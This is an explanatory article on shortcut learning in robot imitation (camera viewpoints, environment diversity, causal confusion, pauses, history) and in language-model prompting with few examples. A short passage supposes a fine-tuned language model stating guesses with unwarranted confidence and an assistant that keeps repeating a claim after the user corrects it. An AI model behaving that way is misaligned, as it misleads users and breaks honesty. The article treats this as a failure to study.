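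The real-robot experiment closely resembles the mug and bowl example. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy often reached for the wrong bag. Its shortcut score was 0.6 and its success rate was 0.2.

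They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75, even though neither bag was the target in the added recordings. Training on one task filmed from both sides was apparently enough for the policy to learn that the viewpoint didn't determine what to do.

The experiment was small, with ten attempts per condition, and including the third object also added training data. The researchers didn't report a comparison that added the same number of one-sided recordings. However, generating artificial views of the existing recordings also improved results, though by less. This added no new demonstrations, so the extra quantity is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

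Five camera positions may be a reasonable goal. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) recorded its real-world demonstrations from five positions, and its policy then worked with repositioned and even hand-held cameras, though the policy was also designed to cope with new views. Its remaining failures came mainly from targets at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the robot blocking its own view.

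### More places instead of more repetitions

Recording in a different room changes the background, lighting and clutter. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much this variation helps. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, mainly of pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad, and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. All the tests used places or objects that were not in the training data.

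The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law:

1 − score = β × Mᵅ

where M is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and α is negative. For pouring water, the score rose from 0.14 with one environment to 0.74 with sixteen, according to the figures quoted in *HubEgo-100K* (2026). Repetition had no such steady effect. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 environment-object pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or roughly 50 per pair each time. The benefit of more environments also remained when Lin and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations constant.

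With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair, policies for four tasks succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time in eight new environments with new objects. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon. Under the power law, each added pair helps less, and the researchers estimate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs.

Lin and colleagues recommend using one object per environment. Each environment then fully predicts its object, so the measure between the two would be 1.0, but this is consistent with the ten-viewpoint result. Every environment showed the same task, and the bottle's position was random, so the policy could infer from the kitchen which bottle it would see, but not where on the table the bottle stood or what to do with it. In the ten-viewpoint experiment, the viewpoint predicted the task itself. So u should contain only what changes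 the right action. Using a different mug in every kitchen is fine, but using mugs in one kitchen and bowls in another would let the kitchen predict the action.

The study provides little evidence about cameras on tripods, because the camera on these grippers moves with the hand. The person would still have to vary the viewpoint of a fixed camera separately.

Later work supports the main finding. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) kept the number of cup-stacking demonstrations at 1,000 while varying the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily with the number of worlds. *EgoVerse* (2026) found the same with four hours of video of people working, divided among four to eight scenes. But that study mostly measured how well a model predicted people's movements, and Lin and colleagues found that such prediction errors often don't match performance on a real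 robot. *HubEgo-100K* also cites results showing that π0.5, a successor to π0, improved as its data went from 3 to 104 locations and came close to a model trained in the test homes.

According to the review *Physical AI* (2026), the most consistent finding in this area is that diversity matters more than volume, though controlled studies are rare. The benefit also depends on what varies. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), where policies learned from their own attempts, training on one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in new scenes by as much as 36.5 percentage points, but the gain didn't carry over to new objects. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) concludes that variety in environments and objects is crucial, while other kinds matter less or even interfere with learning. Someone who expects the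 robot to face new mugs should record different mugs, not just different kitchens.

### Deciding what to vary next

A person recording demonstrations can't vary every feature, and the one that causes the most failures isn't necessarily the best one to work on. The robot may need hundreds of recordings to handle that feature better, but only twenty to improve on another. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) use existing recordings to estimate how much the robot would improve with more recordings that vary each feature.

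For each feature, they leave out the recordings that vary it, add them back in stages, and train a policy at each stage. Four stages are often enough. They fit the curve

success = 1 − a × nᵇ

to the results, where n is the total number of recordings in training and b is negative. Extending each curve shows which feature would bring the largest gain for a given number of new recordings. The researchers found it best to do this for features in pairs, such as camera and lighting together, and to spend the whole budget on the most promising pair.

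With 100 new demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks, this method raised average success to 66.9%. Dividing the demonstrations equally among the features gave 55.4%, and using them all for the feature with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%. On real robots, the method beat the alternatives by up to 26%, although each policy had only about 15 test runs. Zha and colleagues left the background out of the real tests because it had a negligible effect, which is consistent with the table above, where it was the least harmful visual change.

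The method requires a series of extra training runs, plus tests of every policy. Zha and colleagues also tried a version that compares the policies' internal representations of scenes instead of running the robot, and it worked almost as well. Even that is probably too much trouble for a single task with fifty recordings, so the person could simply vary the camera first and the background last.

### Editing the pictures

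Changing the images afterwards takes less work than recording again. In the experiment with the two bags, Xing and colleagues used a model that generates new views of a scene to produce right-hand views of the left-hand recordings and vice versa. Fine-tuning π0 on the result reduced the shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success from 0.2 to 0.55. This achieved most of the benefit of the third object without any new demonstrations.

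They also swapped objects between pictures. In another pair of tasks, a banana was always seen from the left on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon from the right on a bare table. Software cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other object in its place. It then put the original object back elsewhere in the scene as a distractor. The policy trained on the edited pictures followed instructions in new combinations much more often, both in simulation and on the real robot. The researchers measured shortcut behaviour rather than task completion, so the result shows that the robot went for the right object more often but doesn't show whether it could handle the object.

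Lighting is easier to synthesize accurately, because light from separate sources adds together. *RoboLight* (2026) recorded the same robot movements in a closed box under different lights, then blended the images to create unrecorded lighting conditions.

Changes in viewpoint are harder to handle than changes in lighting or distractors. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) added static scenes to the training data, with several altered versions of each. Increasing the number of scenes from 100 to 10,000 raised success from new viewpoints only from 27% to 43%. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the number of versions of each from 5 to 20 raised it from 38% to 48%. The gains grew with the logarithm of the number of scenes, which the paper interprets as a sign that viewpoint requires more varied data than the other two.

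It may help to tell the training procedure which images show the same moment. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a policy to produce the same movement for different views of the same moment. This worked better than ordinary training on the same images, and the improvement extended to camera positions that the training pairs didn't cover. For the mug, the person could record every demonstration with two cameras at once, which would supply these pairs and prevent either camera from becoming linked to a task. *AnyCamVLA* instead adapts the camera image while the robot is running, which requires no retraining.

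Editing demonstrations varies only the features someone thought to change, and the software can introduce flaws. Xing and colleagues also note that they haven't shown their edits work on very large datasets.

### Whether broad training makes this unnecessary

The newest generalist robot policies may make these precautions unnecessary. If a model has already been trained on data from thousands of rooms and camera positions, its actions should not depend on the viewpoint, and a few careless recordings might do no harm.

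Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a model of the same name on data from many robots and homes and on videos of people. The model usually succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on tasks for which it has no data, or has data only from other robots. It folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the researchers had collected no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

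Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the model completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on Figure's human-behaviour data. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, adds that both versions had the same design and the same demonstrations of the three tasks, recorded elsewhere. The pretraining therefore accounts for the difference, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the pretraining data's breadth from that of its size.

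*Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how Generalist's GEN-1.5 model attempts a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with the objects in new positions and no change to its weights. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A single demonstration can't vary anything, so the model must have learned in earlier training which details are incidental.

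The π0.7 experiments suggest that much of the benefit of more robot data comes from its variety rather than its volume. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the fifth of the data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did significantly worse on unseen tasks. They also sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Without labels, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse. When each recording had labels for its speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving with the weaker recordings included. The labels let the model distinguish slowness and clumsiness from the task itself.

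Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same fragmented structure can harm generalisation. Their own evidence is indirect, because the ten-viewpoint experiment changed how the viewpoints were assigned, not the amount of data. They also cite earlier work in which policies improved when researchers gave less weight to the most fragmented parts of Open X-Embodiment, and they note that π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics made little use of that collection and relied on more controlled data instead. These findings are consistent with the case for scale, but they suggest that scale helps when the added data connect places, cameras and tasks that were separate before.

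For most people, though, their own recordings are the ones that matter. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers fine-tune the company's latest models on recordings they upload. π0 had also been trained broadly before Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it, yet 20 one-sided recordings of each task were enough to teach it the shortcut. Newer models may be harder to mislead this way, but switching the camera halfway through each task takes only a few minutes.

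## Deciding what the learner sees: history, timing and hidden information

A person can move a camera between recordings, but can't similarly vary features that the demonstrator's own actions produce. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained by behavioural cloning to drive a car from pictures of both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes, the light comes on, and the driver keeps braking for a second or two.

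The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it also predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking now. The network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian appears, so the car doesn't brake. If the engineer covers the dashboard and retrains the network, it has to rely on the pedestrian and drives well. Researchers call the first outcome causal confusion, which means that the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of on its cause.

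Suppose the engineer records ten minutes of driving at ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes six times. The light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first picture after the driver starts or stops braking, which makes 12 errors in 6,000 pictures. A car that follows this rule will never start to brake, even though the rule is right 99.8% of the time on the recording.

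### Why held-out recordings don't reveal the problem

Engineers usually test a network on recordings held back from training. The brake-light rule would be right about 99.8% of the time on those too, because the light still follows the brake. A network that responds to pedestrians might do slightly worse, since drivers don't always react at the same moment.

The difference appears only when the policy drives. In the recordings, the driver's actions affect the next picture, but on the road the policy's actions do. In the notation of causal inference, the network has learned p(A | X), the probability of action A when picture X occurs in the recordings. It needs p(A | do(X)), the probability that the driver would take action A if somebody set the picture to X. The two probabilities differ here because switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

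De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control problems and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the number had a lower held-out error but also scored lower in the game.

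A record of the past can mislead a policy in the same way, because a car's recent path reveals whether it was slowing down. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past path improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out recordings, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied widely (±2.6 and ±5.7), so they are weak evidence on their own, but interventions also rose, from 1.3 to 2.9.

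Cars trained by behavior cloning also tend to stay put after stopping at a traffic light. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. A stationary car in the recordings is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a policy can predict well by assuming that a stopped car will stay stopped.

### Finding out which inputs to hide

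An engineer who knows about the light can cover it. When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, a two-stage method developed by de Haan and colleagues can help. An input with n separate features gives 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones the policy may use. For Pong, n was 30, so there were over a billion choices. Instead of training a policy for each, the first stage trains one network for all of them. At each training step, the computer picks a random set of features, sets the others to zero, and gives the network a list of the features it kept. The network learns to act as well as it can with any set.

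The recordings can't show which set is right, so the second stage collects new information. In one version, the policy attempts the task with different sets of features, and the computer compares the total rewards. In the other, an expert says what they would do in the situations where the sets lead to the most different actions. In both versions, the computer estimates one weight for each feature instead of scoring every set.

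Trial runs identified the correct inputs for the two control problems after tens of attempts. Questioning the expert also worked on those problems, and took far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert gives the right action for situations the learner's own actions led to. Questioning the expert didn't work on the Atari games.

The method requires each feature to represent a separate thing, such as the ball or the number in Pong. If one feature mixes the two, no choice of features can keep the ball and hide the number. Deliberately mixing the features of one control problem lowered the score from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to an expert.

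*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works without rewards or an expert to question. It relies on people usually being able to control how a demonstration starts. At the first moment, the demonstrator hasn't yet done anything that could link the light to the situation. The engineer randomizes the starting situation, then hides a feature if no part of that situation is statistically linked to both the feature and the expert's next few actions. On two simulated tasks, this performed almost as well as covering the misleading indicator by hand, although a gap remained on one of them. The method still requires separate features and measurements of the starting situation.

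*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement for separate features. A simulated robot learned to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six other cubes lay nearby. A standard policy succeeded in 89% of attempts, but in only 23% once the researchers removed the other cubes. Their method, Causal-ACT, hides features at random in training and then uses trial runs to choose a set of features. It succeeded in 96% of attempts with the other cubes present and 82% without them. A set picked at random achieved only 48% without the other cubes, so the search helped.

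However, it could try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, because the images had 153,600 features. Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in the demonstrations did better still, at 91%. If new recordings are affordable, they are therefore probably the better remedy for clutter, which a person can vary.

Samsami and colleagues choose the learner's inputs using only the recordings. They keep a feature if its past values help to predict the car's speed, and only 2 of 128 features passed this test. In a driving simulator, this reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. But the test is reliable only if the data include everything that influences speed. If the data included the brake light but not the brake pedal, the light would probably pass.

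### Pauses

Suppose the person with the mug hesitates for a second above the shelf before lowering it. At 30 frames a second, the pause produces 30 nearly identical pictures. The recorded action is to stay still in 29 of them and to lower the mug in one. A policy that receives only the current picture has no information about how long it has been waiting. If it always chooses the most common action, it will never lower the mug.

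In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found that 84.9% of their policy's failures on nine simulated two-armed tasks included such stalling. This policy's training favours the median action, which in the mug example is to stay still. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement and can therefore reproduce rare actions as well as common ones, stalled in 22.3% of its failures. Stalling can also occur when the training data contains no pauses, as it did in 90% of a real robot hand's failures to fit a connector into a socket. The researchers suggest that differences between the training simulation and the real world were partly responsible.

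To prevent stalls, the researchers removed pauses from the demonstrations by deleting small movements, and had the robot carry out 40 predicted steps instead of 20 before looking again. Stalling fell to 3.5% of failures, but overall success often fell too, even after extensive tuning. People tend to make small movements where a task requires precision, so the filter probably removed some of the most useful data. The researchers got better results by detecting a stall and moving the arm slightly back towards its starting position before letting the policy continue. This raised success by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation, and by 15 to 35 points on the connector task, with 20 attempts per condition.

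A filter that removes only complete stops is less risky. *SCAP* (2026) deletes a frame only if every joint moves by less than 0.0001 radians, about 0.006 degrees, and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.1 millimetres. *SCAP* warns that deleting these frames doesn't justify skipping waits for contact when the robot is in use. If the gripper needs half a second to get a firm hold on the mug, that wait is part of the task.

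### Several movements at once

Many robot policies predict a series of movements, known as an action chunk, and the robot carries out part of it before looking again. A chunk that begins during a pause can include the movement that ends the pause, which keeps the robot from stalling there. But the robot can't react to changes until it looks again, which takes as long as a second in some systems.

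Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that executing several movements between observations mainly makes up for a lack of memory. To test this, they wrote a program that demonstrated how to attach a table leg, basing each action only on information the policy would also have. Policies trained on these demonstrations did best with a new observation after every movement. The researchers then added human habits to the program, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Policies trained on these new demonstrations did better with several movements between observations. With shorter intervals, they often hovered over the leg without picking it up. Three rounds of corrective demonstrations didn't fix this, because the corrections contained the same habits.

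Giving the policy more memory helped up to a point. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, a policy that saw two frames did best with eight movements between looks, succeeding 75% and 80% of the time. A policy that saw eight frames did best with two movements between looks, succeeding 90% and 85% of the time. With twelve frames, the best result on both tasks was 75%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the differences are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared in four simulated tasks.

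Zeng and colleagues recommend trying four to eight frames, but most of their experiments used at least 200 demonstrations. With 100, even the policy trained on demonstrations from the program without human habits did best with four movements between observations. Someone with fifty mug recordings should probably keep the longer chunks.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

People who steer a robot remotely often work more slowly than the robot could, and the policy copies their pace. Doubling the playback speed quadruples the accelerations and therefore the forces on a mug of coffee, which may spill. The gripper also takes as long to close as before, so the arm may lift before the grip is secure. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists two methods for higher speeds. DemoSpeedup accelerates the demonstrations, and SAIL executes the learned policy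 faster. Another option is to label each recording with its speed, as the developers of π0.7 did, so that the policy can learn fast movements from recordings in which the operator moved fast.

### Whether current policies rely too much on the past

Most vision-language-action models still receive only the current observation, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field. This is partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and can lead to causal confusion. Without a history, a model can't keep track of how many spoonfuls of sugar it has already put in a cup.

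Some policies that see the past rely on it too much, and others too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, both for the demonstrations and for the policies' own runs. They then divided the error on the demonstrations by the error on the runs. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict from its previous ones than the demonstrator's were, which is a sign that the policy is copying its past actions.

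Older policies, which output a single best estimate, scored above 1. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, and their actions depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less than those in the demonstrations did. Jerky movement would also lower the ratio, so a low score doesn't prove that these policies ignored the past. But when the researchers trained them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict the next ones, the ratio came close to that of the demonstrations. The full method, which also trains the image-processing part of the network separately, roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories.

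Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that adding history was less harmful than earlier work had suggested. One common network design failed badly with long histories, but another still performed well, especially with more data. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and later return it to its original place. Policies with long histories that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the right place, so their failures came mainly from poor handling rather than poor memory. When demonstrations were scarce, training one policy on histories of different lengths raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

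The disagreement continues. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding history often makes policies worse, and gives its policy only a few key frames from the past. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion, copying and the amount of data that long histories require among the obstacles. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) calls copying a significant challenge and cites a remedy from self-driving that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

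By contrast, *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gave a vision-language-action model its long video history directly. The model achieved the best results so far on four memory benchmarks and matched the strongest models without memory on general tasks. It builds on a pretrained model that already handles video, which may explain why the history didn't hurt performance. For new robot policies of this kind, too little memory now seems a greater risk than too much. However, a small policy trained from scratch on a few dozen recordings could still learn to copy its own previous actions.

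### What the demonstrator knew

A policy can also fail because the demonstrator used information that the learner never receives. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the recordings, an expert who knows where the prize is opens each box half the time and always gets the prize.

A learner that doesn't know where the prize is can only pick a box at random, say box 1. But in the recordings, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was in it. If the learner treats its own choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

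P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The learner is now certain of a prize that it has only an even chance of getting. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correction is to treat the learner's own action as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½

The learner should then update only on what it finds in the box. If the prize stays in the same place and the learner finds a frog, it can open the other box next time.

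Something similar could happen when a company fine-tunes a language model on answers written by specialists. Suppose the specialists confidently state the dates of obscure treaties, which the model doesn't know. The examples show precise, confident answers but not how the specialists knew them. The model may learn to answer that way even when it is guessing, and then treat its guess as established in the rest of the reply. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has corrected it. Neither that conversation nor the boxes show how often fine-tuned models do this.

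The simplest precaution with a robot is to limit the demonstrator to the information the robot will have. If the person moving the mug watches only the robot's camera feed, they can't steer around an obstacle that the camera doesn't show.

Where this isn't possible, the history may reveal what the demonstrator knew. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline staff who set ticket prices. The staff know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and a learner can partly infer these from past prices. But the recorded prices also reflect fluctuating operating costs that the staff didn't know about when they set their profit margins. The learner shouldn't mistake the effect of those costs for the staff's intentions.

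The proposed solution uses a delay. If the effect of a cost change lasts fewer than k steps, history from k steps ago can't contain it. The method therefore looks for a policy π whose errors are unrelated to that older history:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the history up to that moment. The policy itself still uses the full history. The method outperformed earlier ones in simulation, but it assumes that the disturbance simply adds to the action and that somebody can estimate k. The longer disturbances last, the less the older history reveals about the present, and the less accurate the method becomes.

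### What to keep, mask or delay

The table gives a starting point for each kind of input. When the right choice is unclear, it is best to train the policy both ways and compare the two versions on the actual task, because held-out error can be lower with the misleading input. Twenty attempts per version will reveal only large differences. Gaze recordings or markers from the demonstrator can also help identify what matters.

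| Input | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that the demonstrator responded to, such as the mug or a pedestrian | Keep | The same images also contain incidental features |
| Signs of the learner's own last action, such as a brake light | Mask | The policy may not notice when a command has failed |
| The last few frames | Keep if the demonstrations contain pauses or repeated attempts and there are enough of them, perhaps 200 | More data and computing; without these frames, the robot needs longer chunks and reacts later |
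| Earlier events, such as where a block came from | Delay: supply a few older frames and leave out the most recent past | Somebody has to choose the frames, and the policy can't see how fast things are moving |
| Past positions and speeds | Mask in a random half of the training examples | Reduces copying but may not stop it |
| Frames in which nothing moves | Remove, except for waits that the task requires | Somebody has to check which waits matter |
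| Facts that only the demonstrator knows | Give them to the learner, or hide them from the demonstrator | Extra sensors, or slower and more difficult demonstrations |

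## Choosing and arranging examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt have no camera angle, but they do have an order, a length, a topic and a tone, and a handful of them can't vary all of these independently. Suppose a user wants a language model to sort reviews into positive and negative, and gives it these four examples:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The soup was superb and the staff were kind. | 1 |
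| A dull film with a silly ending. | 0 |
| Best pizza I've had in years. | 1 |
| I walked out of the cinema after an hour. | 0 |

Suppose a prompt labels two positive restaurant reviews 1 and two negative film reviews 0. The label 1 could then mean "positive" or "about a restaurant". The review "A gripping film from start to finish" would get a 1 if the labels stand for sentiment and a 0 if they stand for topic.

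Adding that review to the prompt with the label 1 rules out the topic reading. But the rule "1 if the review is positive or about a restaurant" still fits all five examples, because none of them is a negative restaurant review. Adding a sixth, "The waiter forgot us and the fish was cold", with the label 0, rules out that rule and balances the labels again at three each. On the measure of dependence used for the robot recordings, the link between sentiment and topic falls from 1.0 with four reviews to 0.08 with six. Two reviews of each combination of sentiment and topic would bring it to 0.

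### Which reading models prefer

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave models prompts of this kind, using real reviews, online comments and questions where AmbiBench used artificial sentences. Each prompt had 16 examples in random order, eight with each label, and two features predicted the label equally well. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 conflict tests. For each feature, they calculated

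accuracy on h = share of test cases in which f(x) = h(x)

where f(x) is the model's label for case x and h(x) is the label that the feature calls for. The accuracies on the two features add up to 100%, so 50% means that the model has no preference.

The experiments compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, the version trained to follow instructions. Both models generally labeled reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length, final punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". With online comments, neither had a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion mentioned. The models differed on tasks with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the sentences shared the same words, while text-davinci-002 relied on the meaning.

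Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature, such as topic or length. The table shows the average accuracy on that feature after each change to the prompt, calculated from the published figures.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels are 0 and 1) | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
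| A standard explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples separate the two features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

An ideal learner choosing between two rules would score 100% after one example that separates them. Text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature only about half the time after eight such examples. A fifth review that logically rules out one reading may therefore not be enough to make the model follow the other. The models already lean toward sentiment, so a user who wants sentiment is fairly safe, but a user who wants the reviews sorted by topic should also change the labels to "restaurant" and "film".

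How well that works depends on the feature. For pairs of sentences from either government documents or fiction, label words naming the source raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on that feature from 28.7% to 95.5%. Label words naming length lowered its accuracy on length from 27.3% to 22.8%. Si and colleagues concluded that features unrelated to meaning are hard to convey by any of these methods. Both models are very old, so the exact percentages matter less than the design, which anyone can repeat with a current model and a few dozen conflict tests.

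### When prior knowledge makes a few examples enough

Four reviews can be enough if the model only has to recognise a task it already knows. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes examples as priming the model to select the right background knowledge.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples for 26 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, though it should have collapsed if the models had been learning the rule from the examples. In many of the models, replacing the example texts with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered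 it by 5 to 16. The models apparently used the examples to learn what kind of text to expect and which labels to choose from, and supplied the rule themselves.

This result is now mostly of historical interest. Even then, one of the models lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks when every label was wrong. The following year, Wei and colleagues and Pan and colleagues tested models on reversed or meaningless labels. According to Si and colleagues, models could learn these from the examples, but only larger ones could override the labels' usual meanings. A user therefore can't count on larger models to ignore labeling mistakes.

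Models still rely on prior knowledge, however. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a task with no familiar meaning. Each example was a pair of numbers below 100 labeled "Baz" or "Rud". On a graph of the two numbers, a straight line separated the Baz pairs from the Rud pairs, and the researchers varied its angle. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, up to 200 examples of each label in a prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same order.

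Both methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs, but the prompted model had stronger biases. It favoured a line at 45 degrees, which separates pairs by which number is larger. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60 degrees. Traces of this bias remained after 200 examples of each label. The fine-tuned model also did better at some angles than others, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker. The same biases appeared in newer and larger models, several of which learned the task less well than Llama 3 8B did.

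Because a model has prior knowledge, a few examples are enough when the user wants the task it would have guessed. That knowledge hinders the model when the intended rule is close to a familiar one but different, such as a company's own definition of an urgent complaint. The user then needs examples where the familiar rule gives the wrong answer, and perhaps fine-tuning if a prompt full of them isn't enough.

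### One wrong example among eight

A single mistake in the examples can do a lot of harm when the model can't get the rule from prior knowledge. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, March 2026), models had to work out what an unknown arithmetic operator did, or what invented words meant ("blimontar glemorax" was a red hat). Without examples, they did no better than chance. The researchers corrupted one example and left the others correct.

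In the arithmetic task, for instance, seven examples might use addition, as in "3 ? 4 = 7", and one might use multiplication, as in "2 ? 5 = 10". The right answer to "6 ? 3" is then 9. The evidence for addition is overwhelming even if the learner expects mistakes. Suppose the learner initially considers the two operators equally likely and assumes that each example follows the true operator with 90% probability and the other one with 10% probability. Seven examples against one then make addition 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as probable as multiplication.

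One corrupted example lowered the models' accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. The loss persisted when the prompt had eight examples. The wrong rule, which would give the answer 18, accounted for 81% of the new errors for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. The size of the loss also depended on the corrupted example's position in the prompt.

Jiao and colleagues found signs of both rules in the models' middle layers and a settled answer only in the late ones. Switching off a few attention heads improved performance with a corrupted example by up to 11% in relative terms. Someone writing a prompt can't do this and can only check every example before using it. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Larger ones may do better, but it would be unwise to assume that seven correct examples cancel out a wrong one.

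### What else the examples convey

Even when every label in a prompt is correct, the examples convey more than the rule. The table lists seven incidental features, illustrated with the review task where it fits.

| Feature | What the model may pick up | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Label balance | Most reviews are positive | Use each label equally often |
| Order | A positive review comes next | Shuffle the examples and try several orders |
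| Length | Long reviews are negative | Give each label both short and long texts |
| Topic and wording | Restaurant reviews are positive | Mix topics within each label, and take examples from the cases the model will meet |
| Difficulty | The cases are simple | Include some as hard as the hardest expected case |
| Format | Answers have headings and lists | Lay out the examples exactly as the answers should look |
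| Tone | Answers are cheerful | Write in the intended tone, or vary it if it doesn't matter |

Language models tend to favour the label that appears most often in the examples and the one that appears last. Zhao and colleagues identified both tendencies in 2021. Si and colleagues controlled for them with balanced labels, random order and calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to correct for an overall bias towards one label. Anyone can balance the labels and shuffle the examples, but calibration requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every service provides.

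Balancing the labels isn't enough if their order forms a predictable pattern. The four reviews at the start of this section are labeled 1, 0, 1, 0, so the next label in the pattern is 1. Confavreux and colleagues tested this kind of alternation in their number task. In all ten runs, Llama 3 8B continued the pattern and gave every new pair the first label, whatever the numbers were, even when the pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label. A less regular order, such as 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, had little or no effect on accuracy.

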